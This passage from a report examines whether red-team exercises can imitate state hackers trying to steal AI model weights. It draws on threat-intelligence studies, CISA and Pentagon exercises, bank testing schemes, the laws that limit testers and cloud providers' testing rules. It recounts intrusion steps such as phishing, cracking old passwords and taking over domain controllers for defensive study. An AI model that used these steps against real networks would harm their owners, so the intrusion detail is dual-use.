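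The researchers compared the vendors' "indicators", which are internet addresses, domain names and digital fingerprints of malicious files that defenders can search for. The two feeds contained 420,173 indicators from 2013 to 2018. Even for the 22 hacking groups that both vendors claimed to track, only 2.5 to 4 percent of the indicators appeared in both feeds, depending on the type. When both vendors had an indicator, one got it about a month after the other on average. *Commercial threat intelligence*, Bouwman's summary of the research, put the overlap across all the feeds' data at no more than 13 percent.

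A method from ecology gives a rough estimate of how many indicators both vendors missed. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist marks one catch, releases it and counts the marked fish in a second catch. Suppose the two vendors found 1,000 different indicators in total, including 40 that both found, and each had a feed of 520. The second vendor found 40 of the first vendor's 520, or about 8 percent, so it presumably finds about 8 percent of all indicators. That implies a total of 6,760, about 85 percent of which both vendors missed.

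This estimate assumes that the vendors search independently, and they don't. It will be too high if their clients are in different regions or industries, because their feeds will overlap less, and too low if both vendors focus on the same famous attacks.

Indicators are also a poor measure of methods. An attacker can use a new internet address for every victim, as the BRICKSTORM group did, while breaking in the same way each time. Two vendors could accurately describe the same technique and have no indicators in common. The low overlap is therefore less of a problem than it seems for a red team that wants to copy techniques.

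Later work included techniques and still found large gaps. *The CTI Echo Chamber* (Suarez-Roman, Marciori and colleagues, 2026) used an OpenAI model to extract details from 13,308 public threat reports spanning 20 years. Human experts checked 100 of the reports and judged about 95 percent of the extracted details correct. For the 100 groups that appeared most often, the researchers then collected everything published about each group's techniques, motives, and targeted industries and countries. For a typical group, the best single publisher had reported less than 30 percent of this information, and it took more than 14 publishers to cover nearly all of it.

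The 30 most prolific publishers shared an average of 23.4 percent of their information on the groups they had in common. Across all publishers, the figure was 1.3 percent. Some of the disagreement is artificial, because publishers give the same group different names and the researchers could match only some of them. Their collection was also incomplete, containing about 58 percent of the reports that a sample of major vendors had published in 2021. But the percentages still overstate coverage in one respect, because they are measured only against information that somebody had published.

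A red team can reduce this problem cheaply by reading widely. Buying one expensive feed helps less, because commercial feeds are often limited to one provider's data, as *Kitten or Panda?* pointed out.

### What vendors choose to publish

Vendors do not publish everything they see. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay argued in *A tale of two cybers* that public threat reports mainly advertise paid services, so vendors prefer to write about famous attackers, wealthy victims and unusual methods. A researcher at one vendor told them that a public report needed something unique, such as a zero-day.

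They tested the argument on 629 reports by security companies and 71 by independent research centres, published between 2009 and 2018. They looked for attacks on civil society, such as activists, journalists and charities, who are common targets but bring security companies little business. Only 82 of the company reports (13 percent) discussed such attacks, and 22 (about 4 percent) focused on them. Eight tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets, although the research group Citizen Lab had found spyware infrastructure in 51 countries by 2018.

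Nobody knows what share of all attacks hits civil society, so the 13 percent figure alone doesn't prove neglect. The reports on APT28, a Russian military hacking group, strengthen the case. Only 15 of the companies' 57 reports on the group mentioned civil society, but when the security firm SecureWorks counted the targets of one of the group's email campaigns, 36 percent were activists, journalists and similar people. Only nine of the 57 reports mentioned the group's password-stealing emails, a simple method it used heavily.

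The bias Maschmeyer and colleagues found is partly reassuring for AI developers. They are rich, prominent companies and likely targets of China, so vendors have a strong commercial reason to study attacks on them, although the victim may not allow publication. Vendors' preference for unusual methods is more important. Advanced intrusions may be harder to catch, which would make them underrepresented in the public record, but a vendor that catches one is more likely to write about it, which has the opposite effect.

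An invented example shows how the two effects interact. Suppose states carry out 100 intrusions and use a zero-day in 20 of them. Defenders detect 40 of the 80 ordinary intrusions but only 2 of the 20 that used a zero-day, so zero-days make up about 5 percent of the 42 known cases. If vendors then publish both zero-day cases but only 10 of the 40 ordinary ones, the share rises to 17 percent of the 12 public cases. This is close to the true 20 percent only by chance. With slightly different numbers, the public share could be far too high or far too low, and nobody can tell which from public data.

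### What a red team copies

A red team that bases its attack on published reports copies only the state activity that defenders caught and somebody chose to publish. Many teams plan with ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques maintained by the research organisation MITRE. Suarez-Roman and colleagues found 833 of its 898 techniques in their collection. This overlap is weak evidence that either source is complete, because MITRE compiles the catalogue largely from public reports, and a technique that nobody has reported would probably be missing from both.

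Copying can also make the test too easy for the defenders. When Mandiant described BRICKSTORM, it released a program that scans for the backdoor, along with detection rules for other companies. A red team that installed an exact copy would be using malware that defenders already had the means to recognise. But Yoder and colleagues found no case in which the real group had used the same malware sample twice.

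Copying the approach makes more sense. A team can write its own simple backdoor, put it on an appliance that the client doesn't monitor and copy a server through vCenter, as the BRICKSTORM intruders did. Living off the land is even easier to imitate, because it needs no special tools and publicity has done little to make it less effective. The commands are still part of Windows, and administrators still need them.

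A red team could better imitate undetected attacks by working with the client's own defenders. After the first attack, the testers and defenders would review it together and mark every step that raised an alarm. The testers would replace those steps and attack again until they found a route that nobody noticed. State hackers who have gone undetected have also found such routes, although they may have used tools and knowledge that the testers lack. Each round takes weeks, so the client would have to pay for a much longer engagement than usual.

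## Exercises in which red teams imitated state attackers

Breach records leave out intrusions that nobody noticed. Red-team exercises avoid this problem because the attackers know what they did and can compare their records with the defenders' afterwards. An exercise is therefore the closest thing to an experiment on how well an organisation would resist a state, though a rough one, because the attackers are only imitating a state. Most clients keep the results secret, and the fullest public accounts come from teams that work for the US government.

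### Five months inside a federal agency

The US cybersecurity agency CISA is allowed to look for weaknesses in the networks of other civilian agencies without asking or warning them. In 2023 it used this power to test a large agency, which it did not name, in an exercise called SILENTSHIELD. The team had contacts inside the agency, but the security operations centre, which watches the network for intruders, knew nothing about the test. The covert attack lasted five months, and the team then spent three months helping the defenders improve. CISA (2024) describes the exercise in unusual detail.

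The team first scanned the agency's internet-facing machines and found a web server with a known flaw in an Oracle program, which the agency had left unfixed for three months. The team did not need a zero-day, but it may have had to write or adapt an exploit itself, because it attacked the server about two weeks before a popular free attack kit included an exploit for the flaw.

The flaw let the team into a group of servers running the Solaris operating system. Old backup files there contained a scrambled administrator password, which the team worked out by trying a list of common passwords. It later captured the password of an account used by the agency's vulnerability scanner, which gave it control of every Solaris server. The team still could not enter the agency's main Windows network because it had no passwords for that network.

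So the team turned to phishing. It chose employees who regularly dealt with the public, and one of them ran the malicious program it sent. The team used that employee's computer to find a file of passwords that a former employee had left on a shared drive. The file included the passwords of two powerful accounts, which nobody had changed in more than eight years. The team used these accounts to reach a server where administrators logged in, waited for an administrator with control over the whole network to log in, and took over that person's session. It then copied the login credentials for every account from the domain controller, the kind of server that Volt Typhoon usually targeted.

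The agency's network also had trusted connections to other federal organisations. The team cracked a weak password at one partner, used that account to find another weak password at a second partner, and got into a machine there. CISA noted that ordinary tests rarely cover such routes, partly because different organisations own the networks.

The defenders saw parts of the intrusion but missed it as a whole. Security software quarantined several of the team's tools, including the program in the phishing email, but the staff did not always review its alerts. System administrators noticed strange activity on a Solaris server and investigated it for weeks without the security centre finding out. The team watched them investigate, then reinstalled its program under a different name and connected it to a different outside machine. At one point a fault made another program send 8 gigabytes of data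 in an afternoon, and the agency's tools did not flag the traffic as unusual. An AI developer that expects to notice its model weights leaving the network should check that its own tools would flag such a transfer.

After reaching its main goals, the team used a wider range of often cruder methods to get the defenders' attention. This didn't work either, so after five months it told the security centre about the test. The team could therefore have stayed for at least five months, which is longer than the 122-day median that Mandiant reported for espionage intrusions. The agency kept some of its logs for only 60 to 90 days, so investigators starting then might have found no record of the break-in.

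The agency's defenders were used to catching its internal red team, whose habits they knew. CISA's team used more than seven remote-control programs, some custom-made, and got past nearly all the existing detection rules. An AI developer that hires the same testing firm every year could end up with defenders who are good at catching only that firm.

A good private team could have carried out most of this attack, leaving aside the legal right to enter the partners' networks. But the exercise doesn't show that CISA's team was as capable as a state, because a competent attacker and an excellent one would both get into a target with eight-year-old administrator passwords.

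### Three months at an infrastructure operator

A second test was harder for the attackers. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (advisory AA24-326A) describes a three-month test that a US critical-infrastructure operator requested. The red team sent tailored emails to 13 employees. One employee ran two malicious programs, but a security control the team hadn't known about stopped both.

The team then searched the operator's internet-facing machines and found an old service with a known flaw. The operator's security staff had already reported the flaw, but its leaders had not made fixing it a priority. The same server also contained a web shell, a small script that lets someone control a server through its website. It was probably left over from a programme that invited outsiders to look for flaws and report them.

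From the web server, the team reached a shared drive with the personal folders of hundreds of users. It found 61 private login keys and a working plain-text password there. About two weeks after getting in, it had compromised a domain controller.

The team considered the web shell so dangerous that it had reported it to the operator straight away, which prompted the defenders to start searching. A week later the defenders declared an incident, and over several weeks they reduced the team's access to four machines. They also noticed a powerful login key being used at unusual times, which led them to another server the team had taken over. Their response was impressive, but it began with a warning that a real intruder would not have sent.

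The team and its contacts at the operator then agreed that the defenders would report what they saw without blocking it, so that the test could continue. Even so, the team never reached the network that held the operator's industrial control equipment. It took over administrators' workstations in the hope that someone would connect one to a more sensitive network, and checked on them for several weeks. As far as the team could tell, either nobody did or the workstations couldn't contact the team from that network.

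This part of the test is the most relevant to an AI developer that keeps its model weights on an isolated system. The isolation held until the end of the test, even though the red team controlled much of the surrounding network and faced no active resistance after the defenders stood down. But the team's plan depended on an employee eventually moving the wrong computer, and a state can wait years for that.

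CISA publishes only a few of its tests and may choose those with the clearest lessons. But it noted that its red teams gain control of the Windows account system in most engagements, so the two published cases are probably typical in that respect.

### The Pentagon's record

The Pentagon's test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), checks whether weapons and networks work in realistic conditions. It pays for red teams to attack military commands during exercises and publishes the results each year. The teams belong to the armed services and defence agencies, and the NSA certifies them. The office also works with intelligence agencies, so it can use secret information about foreign hackers to compare them with its red teams, which few private clients could do.

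In *Cybersecurity*, its chapter on fiscal 2018, DOT&E reported a gap between its red teams and advanced attackers. It warned that testing against too weak an attacker could give commanders false confidence. Simple techniques still threatened military missions too often. An analysis of four years of exercises also found that red teams preferred stolen passwords to software flaws. DOT&E observed that using a stolen password is less likely to alert defenders, which agrees with what Joyce said about the NSA's hackers.

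A year later, DOT&E's *FY19 Cybersecurity* called the gap "widening". Several teams imitated foreign hackers' malware and methods well. But most could imitate only attackers of moderate ability or less, and none could routinely operate at the level of an advanced state. Several certified teams had lost so much skill that DOT&E could no longer use them effectively.

The most useful diagnosis came in DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program*, the chapter on fiscal 2021. The office compared its teams with what intelligence agencies had reported about advanced attackers and listed five frequent shortcomings:

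- too little time on the target's network
- a limited set of tools
- weaknesses in the teams' methods
- unrealistic rules of engagement
- no plan for a coherent campaign from beginning to end

The rules were unrealistic partly because commanders had other things to practise. If a red team disabled a headquarters' communications on the first morning, the staff might be unable to rehearse anything else, so organisers seldom allowed such attacks.

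An ordinary exercise or test gives a red team only one or two weeks, so the office paid for what it calls persistent cyber operations. These let the team study a network slowly, get in quietly and extend its access long before an exercise begins. The office ran them at six commands in fiscal 2021, but it had so few planners and operators that it described them as more "part-time" than persistent.

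DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* reported that a "large gap" remained in fiscal 2022, with the same five causes. It also reported that military red teams could not fully imitate advanced attackers because the government's intelligence about those attackers was so highly classified.

Persistent operations had become more ambitious by fiscal 2023, according to DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* from the following year. In one, three red teams worked in several regions for about six months, with targets chosen from real intelligence. They handed the access they gained to the red teams in the exercises. DOT&E also supported work on a program that alters the recognisable features of red-team tools so that virus scanners are less likely to catch them. But the teams had lost many experienced operators, and DOT&E expected replacing them to take many years.

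DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists six persistent campaigns. In some, red teams used access gained in one part of the world to prepare attacks in another, as a state might. The office wanted better tools, including ones that use AI. In its *Test and Evaluation Resources* for the same year, it also called for more trained red teams and more expertise in cloud systems, radio links and AI-based attack and defence. The Pentagon has therefore made visible progress in giving red teams more time, but it has found tools and skilled people harder to obtain.

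The office has not published the measurements behind words such as "large" and "widening", and its complaints often come with requests for more resources. But the finding has some credibility because the office was admitting that its own tests were less realistic than they should be. The gap also appeared in several reports over at least five years, although many of the same people may have written them.

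Future reports may contain less evidence. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). GAO, the congressional watchdog, found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle. GAO was examining oversight of weapons programmes, so its finding doesn't show that the red teams became worse.

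### What carries over to private teams

Several of the Pentagon's problems come from the way it runs exercises, and a private client could avoid some of them, as the table shows. Private teams therefore may not fall further short of states than certified military teams do, even though the military teams have some access to secret intelligence.

| Shortcoming in military exercises | Would a private test have the same problem? |
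|---|---|
| Too little time | Less so. The attack phase of a European bank test lasts at least 12 weeks, compared with one or two weeks in an ordinary military exercise. |
| Limited tools | Probably, above all for zero-days. Good firms can write their own implants. |
| Weak methods | It depends on the firm. Some experienced military testers have left for better-paid private jobs. |
| Unrealistic rules | Partly. A ban on disruption matters little when the goal is to copy model weights, but testers still need permission from every network's owner. |
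| No plan for a whole campaign | Not necessarily. European bank tests require attack scenarios and a detailed plan. |

Government teams also have legal powers and intelligence that private firms can't buy. CISA could test a federal agency without its consent and continue into a partner's network, while a private firm would need both organisations to agree. The Pentagon's teams could use real intelligence to choose targets, although secrecy kept some of it from them. But neither had unlimited access. For instance, the Pentagon's cloud contracts did not let its testers independently attack the providers' own infrastructure.

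The Pentagon's findings are therefore good evidence that government employment and NSA certification do not make a red team as capable as an advanced state's hackers. They are much weaker evidence about a particular private firm, which might have better people and more time but poorer access to intelligence.

A more direct comparison would put a private red team and a government one against the same network, but there seems to be no published example. An infrastructure operator could come close by hiring a private firm and then asking CISA for a test. It would have to wait until both tests were over to fix the weaknesses the first team found, or the second team would face a harder target. Few operators would be comfortable with that, but one that was could at least compare the routes each team found and how long its defenders took to notice each team.

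### Bank tests and the help they allow

Red-team tests of banks are closer to what an AI developer can buy, because private firms regularly carry them out. The Bank of England introduced CBEST, its scheme for testing important financial firms, in 2014. As in TIBER-EU, private researchers first profile the likely attackers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, can comment on their work, which gives the testers a limited way to benefit from secret knowledge without receiving it.

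DORA, the EU law that makes such tests compulsory, has applied only since January 2025. A full test can take more than a year, so there is little public evidence yet about the results of these compulsory tests.

CBEST has a longer record, although the results for individual banks are confidential. The Bank of England's published summaries describe weak passwords, excessive access rights, poorly configured systems and staff who fall for deceptive messages. Banks have strong reasons to spend heavily on security, yet these are much the same weaknesses that CISA's teams exploited. But a list of common faults does not show how often testers reached their targets or how much help they needed.

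Testers in these schemes can receive help, called a leg-up, which affects what a test shows. Suppose a team gets stuck at a bank's remote-access gateway in week 8 of a 12-week attack. Without help, it might spend the last month there, and the bank would learn nothing about the systems behind the gateway. If the bank gives the team a working login, it may reach the payment system by week 11. The bank then knows that an intruder with a login can reach the payment system in about three weeks, but it still doesn't know whether a state could have got past the gateway.

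The number of targets reached can therefore be misleading. One bank's testers might reach all three targets with four leg-ups, while another's reach only one but without any help. The first bank may have the better defences. To compare them, a regulator would need to know where each team got stuck, how long it tried and what help it received.

The timing of a leg-up also affects what the client learns. If the testers spend eight weeks trying the gateway before they receive a login, the client gets some evidence of the gateway's strength. Providing the login on the first day forgoes that evidence but allows eight more weeks of testing inside. An AI developer worried about state attackers might prefer the early login, for the same reasons that favour an assumed-breach test.

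At the infrastructure operator, CISA's team received much more help when the defenders stood down. The European Central Bank advises against switching off a security control as a leg-up, and telling the defenders not to intervene has much the same effect. The access the team gained afterwards shows where an unopposed intruder could go, but not that a real intruder could have got there while the defenders were trying to stop it.

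### Where red teams failed

Some military networks held up against red teams. In fiscal 2021, DOT&E reported that red teams struggled to disrupt important missions when well-trained staff actively defended networks that used "zero trust". A zero-trust network checks each request for data, even if it comes from inside. A year later, DOT&E reported that red teams in at least two commands could not break in, and could not move around the network even after being given access.

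In fiscal 2023, defences at the edge of the network were effective at most of the commands and services DOT&E assessed. But red teams that got inside generally succeeded, and DOT&E warned that a persistent attacker would very probably get through any outer defence given enough time.

The red teams' failures are hard to interpret because the office doubted that its teams could imitate an advanced state attacker. In fiscal 2022 it concluded that network defences had improved against low- and mid-level attackers, but that it had little data on whether forces could keep working under attack from an advanced one. The two commands that kept the red teams out might not have kept out a state.

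The exercises support Joyce's view that modest methods are often enough against ordinary organisations. CISA's team took control of a federal agency using a known flaw, a deceptive email and some old passwords. But the exercises don't show that the same methods would work against the best-defended networks, where the Pentagon's teams sometimes failed and an attacker might need better tools or much more time. An AI developer can't assume that its network is among the best defended just because it spends a lot on security. It would first have to show that competent testers, with plenty of time and a foothold inside, could not reach the weights.

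An attacker might get around a network's defences by entering the building. In fiscal 2025 the Pentagon sent red teams on nine missions to test physical security. DOT&E reported that at several sites the teams found weaknesses that let someone who got inside attack the network.

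## What the law and the contract forbid a tester to do

The Pentagon could send red teams into its bases because it controls those bases. A private client can likewise let testers into its own buildings and computers, but it can consent only for what it controls. Without consent, the same acts would be burglary or computer crime.

### The arrests at an Iowa courthouse

In 2019 Iowa's State Court Administration hired Coalfire, a Colorado security firm, to test the physical and network security of the state's courts. Coalfire gave the job to Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn. According to *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), the client authorised physical testing at five locations. The contract let the testers pose as staff, follow employees through doors and enter restricted areas, but not force doors open or tamper with alarms.

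Early on 11 September, DeMercurio and Wynn entered the Dallas County courthouse, set off an alarm, waited for the police and explained the job to the officers who came. According to their lawyer, six officers told them they were free to go (Diaz, 2026, *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*). The county sheriff, Chad Leonard, had them arrested anyway. He argued that the courthouse belonged to the county, so state court officials had no power to let anyone break into it.

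The county held both men in jail on $100,000 bail, KrebsOnSecurity reported. The charges were third-degree burglary and possession of burglary tools. Their client then confirmed that it had hired Coalfire, but said that it "did not intend, or anticipate" a forced entry into a building, according to SC Magazine.

Clearer drafting could have settled the dispute over whether the contract between Coalfire and the state covered breaking into a courthouse at night. It could not have settled the other dispute, over whether the state could authorise the break-in at all. Only the county could have removed that doubt, by agreeing to the test beforehand.

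Prosecutors dropped the charges on 30 January 2020, after Coalfire talked to the sheriff's office and the county attorney. The testers, DeMercurio and Wynn, sued for wrongful arrest and defamation, and in January 2026 the county agreed to pay them $600,000 (Goodin, 2026, *County pays $600,000 to pentesters it arrested for assessing courthouse security*). They regard the settlement as confirmation that their work was authorised. It is good evidence that the county did not want to defend the arrests at trial, but it sets no precedent on who may authorise entry to a shared public building.

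An AI developer that rents its offices or data-centre space could have the same problem. The developer would be wise to get the landlord's written agreement before testers try to break in.

### American computer law

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a federal crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. It exempts lawfully authorised work by US intelligence agencies. Under the Act, a private tester therefore needs the owner's consent to break into a computer, but an NSA hacker doing such work does not.

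The Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a section of its manual for federal prosecutors revised in May 2022, explains when to bring charges. Consent counts if it comes from a person or body with the authority to give it. Prosecutors must also prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Suppose a client's scope document lists an internet address that the client has given up and a stranger now uses. Testers who attack it in good faith are unlikely to face federal charges.

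Under the policy, breaking some rules of engagement is more likely to lead to charges than breaking others. The department does not accept that breaking a condition in a contract automatically ends a person's permission. A tester who works an hour past the agreed time has probably broken the contract, but not the Act as the department reads it. Opening a database that the contract puts off limits in all circumstances is legally riskier, especially if the client has also set up a technical barrier around it. Entering another person's account on a shared service can also lead to charges.

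The 2022 revision added that prosecutors should decline cases of "good-faith security research". This means accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make that kind of product or its users safer. A red team's uninvited attack on a client's supplier fits this description poorly, because the team would be breaking in secretly for the benefit of one paying client.

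The policy also gives testers little protection. It creates no rights that a defendant can enforce in court, and it doesn't affect civil claims under the Act, as a legal analysis on JD Supra pointed out, so the supplier could still sue. State prosecutors have their own laws and don't have to follow the policy, and a county brought the charges against the Coalfire testers.

### British computer law and its stalled reform

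Liability under Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* also depends on consent. Access is unauthorised unless the person controls access to the data or has the consent of someone who does. The offender must know that the access is unauthorised, but a good motive is no defence. The maximum sentence is two years for simple unauthorised access and ten for intentionally or recklessly impairing a computer. It rises to 14 years for causing or risking serious damage, and to life if the damage threatens lives or national security. The Act applies if either the hacker or the computer is in Britain, so it covers a tester in Britain who attacks a client's foreign supplier.

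British security firms have campaigned for years for a statutory defence that would protect people who access computers without consent for defensive reasons. In February 2026 NCC Group's chief scientist, Chris Anley, told a parliamentary committee that the Computer Misuse Act can put defenders at legal risk for routine investigative work, according to *CSR Bill a “golden opportunity” to reform CMA* (2026) by the CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies for the defence. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, had already promised one for researchers who "meet certain safeguards", in a speech quoted by Computer Weekly.

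The government announced the reform in May 2026, and The Record's *UK moves to shield security researchers in cybercrime law overhaul* reported that legislation should reach Parliament later that year. In late November, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK’s long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* that the government now expects to introduce the bill in 2027.

The planned bill may do very little for red teams. *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, in The Record, cites people briefed on the plans, who said the legal defence would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a flaw. A red team's main work starts after that point. Researchers would also have to be British, do the work themselves and hold an accreditation that about 300 people, or 0.4 percent of the industry's workforce, currently have.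 The government says it is still refining the proposal, but even the campaigners mostly want protection for vulnerability research and threat intelligence, and are not asking for a right to break into a client's suppliers.

The current law also limits what testers can learn about attackers. British researchers commit a crime if they enter a hacker's server to study a campaign, which is roughly what the Dutch intelligence service did to Cozy Bear. One researcher who had entered a criminal's network told a senior police officer, who said not to worry because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Researchers complained to The Record that nobody can buy professional insurance based on that kind of assurance.

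### Intercepting communications

Separate laws protect messages in transit. In the United States, the federal Wiretap Act makes it a crime to intercept the content of a call or an electronic message. One party's consent usually makes the interception legal, but California and some other states require everyone's consent for many conversations. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act makes it a crime to intercept messages without lawful authority, but whoever controls a private network can permit interception on it.

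A red team can often record traffic on the client's office network to look for passwords, if the client has agreed and has told its staff that they may be monitored. But the client can't give the team access to a telephone company's network. States can use their own interception powers there or hack the operator, as GCHQ did at Belgacom.

A state with access to the phone network could intercept the login code texted to an engineer. A tester could instead ask the client for the code and see what the login opens up. The client would learn how much damage a stolen code could do, but not how hard it is to steal one from the phone operator.

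### Targets the client does not control

A client's suppliers, such as SolarWinds for FireEye, are the most important targets outside its control. A supplier can agree to join a test, but some of its staff will then know an attack is coming. The usual solution is to tell only a few of them, as the client does with its own control team.

Employees' home devices are harder to include in a test. In 2022 an attacker used a flaw in media software to break into the home computer of an engineer at LastPass, which makes a password manager. The attacker recorded the engineer's master password as he typed it and used it to reach the company's most sensitive keys. LastPass had no right to let testers attack that computer. The engineer could have agreed to a test, but an engineer who has just signed a consent form will be more careful than usual, and may share the computer with family members who haven't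 consented. A request from an employer is also difficult to refuse.

An employee can lend testers the password to a personal email or social media account, but can't authorise them to attack the login system, which belongs to the provider. A client can partly simulate an attack on employees' personal technology by giving volunteers a spare laptop and a new personal account, set up as they would be at home. Testers could attack the laptop and try to trick the volunteers into revealing the account's password. The test would still miss software that volunteers forgot to mention, such as an old media program on a home computer.

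On a shared service, such as a cloud platform, an attacker can rent an account and try to break into other customers' data. A tester can lawfully try this only between accounts whose owners have agreed, and only within the provider's rules. If the provider allowed it, the client could open two accounts and see whether one can reach the other. This would demonstrate a flaw in the barrier between customers just as well as an attack on a stranger would.

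### Liability, insurance and fear of disruption

Contracts usually forbid more than the law does. A client may lawfully let testers crash its servers, but few clients want them to. An exploit that crashed an AI developer's servers could cut off paying customers or interrupt a training run and waste days of work on thousands of chips.

A testing firm that knowingly goes beyond the client's consent could lose its insurance along with its legal protection. Firms normally carry professional indemnity insurance, and DORA, the EU law on bank testing, requires cover that includes misconduct and negligence. But insurers commonly exclude deliberate illegal acts. Testing contracts also tend to cap what the firm must pay for accidental damage, and to make the client promise that it has the right to authorise the test.

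For illustration, suppose a £200,000 test has a 1 percent chance of causing an outage that costs the client £20 million. The expected damage is £200,000, which doubles the real price of the test. If the contract caps the firm's liability at its fee, the client bears £19.8 million of any such loss. A sensible client might therefore rule out exploits that could crash a machine, or leave its oldest and most fragile systems out of the test.

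Those exclusions help state hackers, who look for the kind of neglected equipment that let them into F5. The client could have the testers attack a copy of a fragile system instead. The copy is safe to crash, but whoever builds it may leave out the forgotten account or odd setting that makes the original vulnerable.

### How far a client can widen the scope

One reply is that clients choose most of these limits themselves. A worried developer can put everything it owns in scope, let the testers work at night for a year and accept the risk of an outage.

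The six breaches described earlier partly support this. At Google, RSA and F5, and in the Microsoft breach that used an old test account, the intruders entered through a computer or account that the victim controlled. Those victims could have authorised a test of that route. FireEye and the State Department could not, because their intruders came through a supplier. So a client that sets a generous scope can cover much of what states have actually done. But when a developer closes the routes it controls, a patient attacker has more reason to use the others, which the developer can test least.

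| Limit on the test | Who can lift it | What the tester still can't match |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The client, by paying more | Years of waiting |
| Working hours | The client | Very little |
| Warning the defenders | The client | A few insiders must still know |
| Deceiving the client's staff at work | The client | Blackmail and threats |
| The client's own sites and fragile systems | The client, if it accepts the risk | An attacker who doesn't care about damage |
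| Rented buildings | The landlord | Very little, once the landlord agrees |
| Suppliers' systems | Each supplier | Attacks on the supplier's own suppliers |
| Home devices and personal accounts | The employee, others who share the device, and the service provider | Surprise |
| Telephone networks and other customers' data | The operator, or each customer | Nearly everything, since few would agree |
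| Breaking in without the owner's consent | A legislature | Whatever the new law leaves out |

Legislatures have lifted some of these limits for particular kinds of target, such as the federal agencies that CISA can test without being invited. DORA requires financial firms' contracts for important technology services to oblige the supplier to cooperate in red-team tests, which spares a bank much of the negotiation. An AI developer outside such a scheme has to negotiate that term with each supplier. A small software firm that depends on the developer's business will probably agree, but a national telephone company has little reason to.

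## Cloud infrastructure that customers' testers may not attack

For many AI developers, the most important supplier is a cloud provider, which rents out computers in its data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic train and run their models largely on rented machines, so their model weights sit on hardware that other companies control. A thief who broke into the provider might copy the weights without entering the developer's own network, and the developer can't authorise testers to attempt the same break-in.

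### Four layers of a cloud service

The top layer of a cloud service is the customer's accounts and software, which for an AI developer include its engineers' logins, the storage that holds the weights and the programs that run the model. The second layer is the provider's management systems, which create and delete machines, check who is logging in and enforce the customer's access rules. The third is the hypervisor, a program that divides one physical computer into several virtual machines and keeps customers out of each other's. The bottom layer is the hardware and the buildings.

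An intruder in a lower layer can often get around the protections above it. Suppose a developer allows only ten engineers to read the weights. The provider's management systems enforce that rule, so an intruder who controlled them might be able to add an eleventh reader. An intruder who controlled the hypervisor could copy the weights from a virtual machine's memory while the model was running, because the weights are usually unencrypted then.

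Developers of the largest models often rent whole machines or whole buildings, so they share few computers with other customers. This reduces the risk of an attack from another customer's virtual machine, but it does little to prevent attacks through the cloud provider's management systems, the layer that Microsoft's stolen signing key belonged to.

### What the three largest providers allow

Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS) can run penetration tests on resources in their own accounts without asking. For red-team exercises, simulated phishing and malware tests, they must submit a request form that fully describes the plan, its risks and the desired outcome. According to Cobalt, a testing firm, any test that controls a program inside the customer's cloud account from outside also needs approval. Most realistic red-team attacks involve this kind of control. Customers may not test AWS's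 own services or any AWS infrastructure outside their account.

The developer's defenders can still be unaware of the test, but someone at AWS will know about it. The exercise is therefore poor evidence of whether AWS would have noticed a real attack.

An older, more detailed version of the policy, AWS's *Penetration Testing*, let testers use any tools they liked and even crash a program if an exploit required it, but did not let them flood a system with traffic. They had to report flaws in AWS's services within 24 hours of finishing, and the customer was liable for any damage to AWS or its other customers. AWS allows no customer testing of at least one service, the call-centre product Connect, because it considers the risk of damage too high.

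Microsoft dropped its approval requirement for tests on Azure, its cloud platform, in June 2017, but an outside testing firm needs written permission from the customer whose systems it will attack and must follow Microsoft's rules of engagement. These rules forbid several things that state hackers do routinely. Testers may not use other people's passwords or keys, even ones that have leaked publicly. They also may not phish Microsoft's employees or use Microsoft's services to phish anyone else, so a red team that wants to phish a developer's staff has to send the emails from outside Microsoft's services.

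Testers who find a flaw in Microsoft's own systems must stop and report it once they have shown it exists. They can't explore the internal network, copy secrets or move to another machine, which is most of what a red team does after getting in. The rules list extracting model weights as an example of forbidden data access. That ban applies to data the testers have no permission to access, so a developer can presumably still let them copy its own weights from its own account.

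Microsoft is more open to tests of the barriers between customers. It encourages testers to open trial accounts and try to reach one account from the other. They may also try to break out of some shared services, such as Azure Functions, which runs small programs for many customers, provided they stop as soon as they succeed. A developer can therefore gather some evidence about these barriers, but not about what an intruder could do after crossing one.

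According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Security FAQ*, customers don't have to tell Google before a penetration test, but the test may affect only their own projects. The company's acceptable use policy prohibits testing its services for vulnerabilities "except as expressly permitted in the Agreement", so a large customer could try to negotiate for permission. The policy also prohibits phishing and distributing malicious software, and it doesn't mention simulations, so a cautious red team would ask for written permission before simulating either.

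The table shows how far a customer's testers can go under these standard terms.

| Layer | What the customer's testers may do |
|---|---|
| The customer's accounts and software | Attack them, within the provider's limits and with AWS's approval for a red-team exercise |
| The provider's management systems | Report a flaw; at Microsoft, show that it exists and then stop |
| The hypervisor and other barriers between customers | At Microsoft, try to cross some of them; at AWS and Google Cloud, nothing without special permission |
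| Hardware and buildings | Nothing without special permission |

### The Pentagon's attempt to get more access

Even the US military struggled to get past these limits. In fiscal 2021 the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reported that the military was storing highly sensitive classified data in commercial clouds under contracts that did not let it independently assess the providers' infrastructure. The office recommended renegotiating those contracts and including a right to realistic testing in new ones. Its director, Nickolas Guertin, had told Congress at his confirmation hearing that the restriction was "a severe limitation", according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOD's testing chief wants cloud contracts to allow for more security checks* (2022). He argued that the only way to learn whether a system can withstand a cyberattack is to attack it in a test environment.

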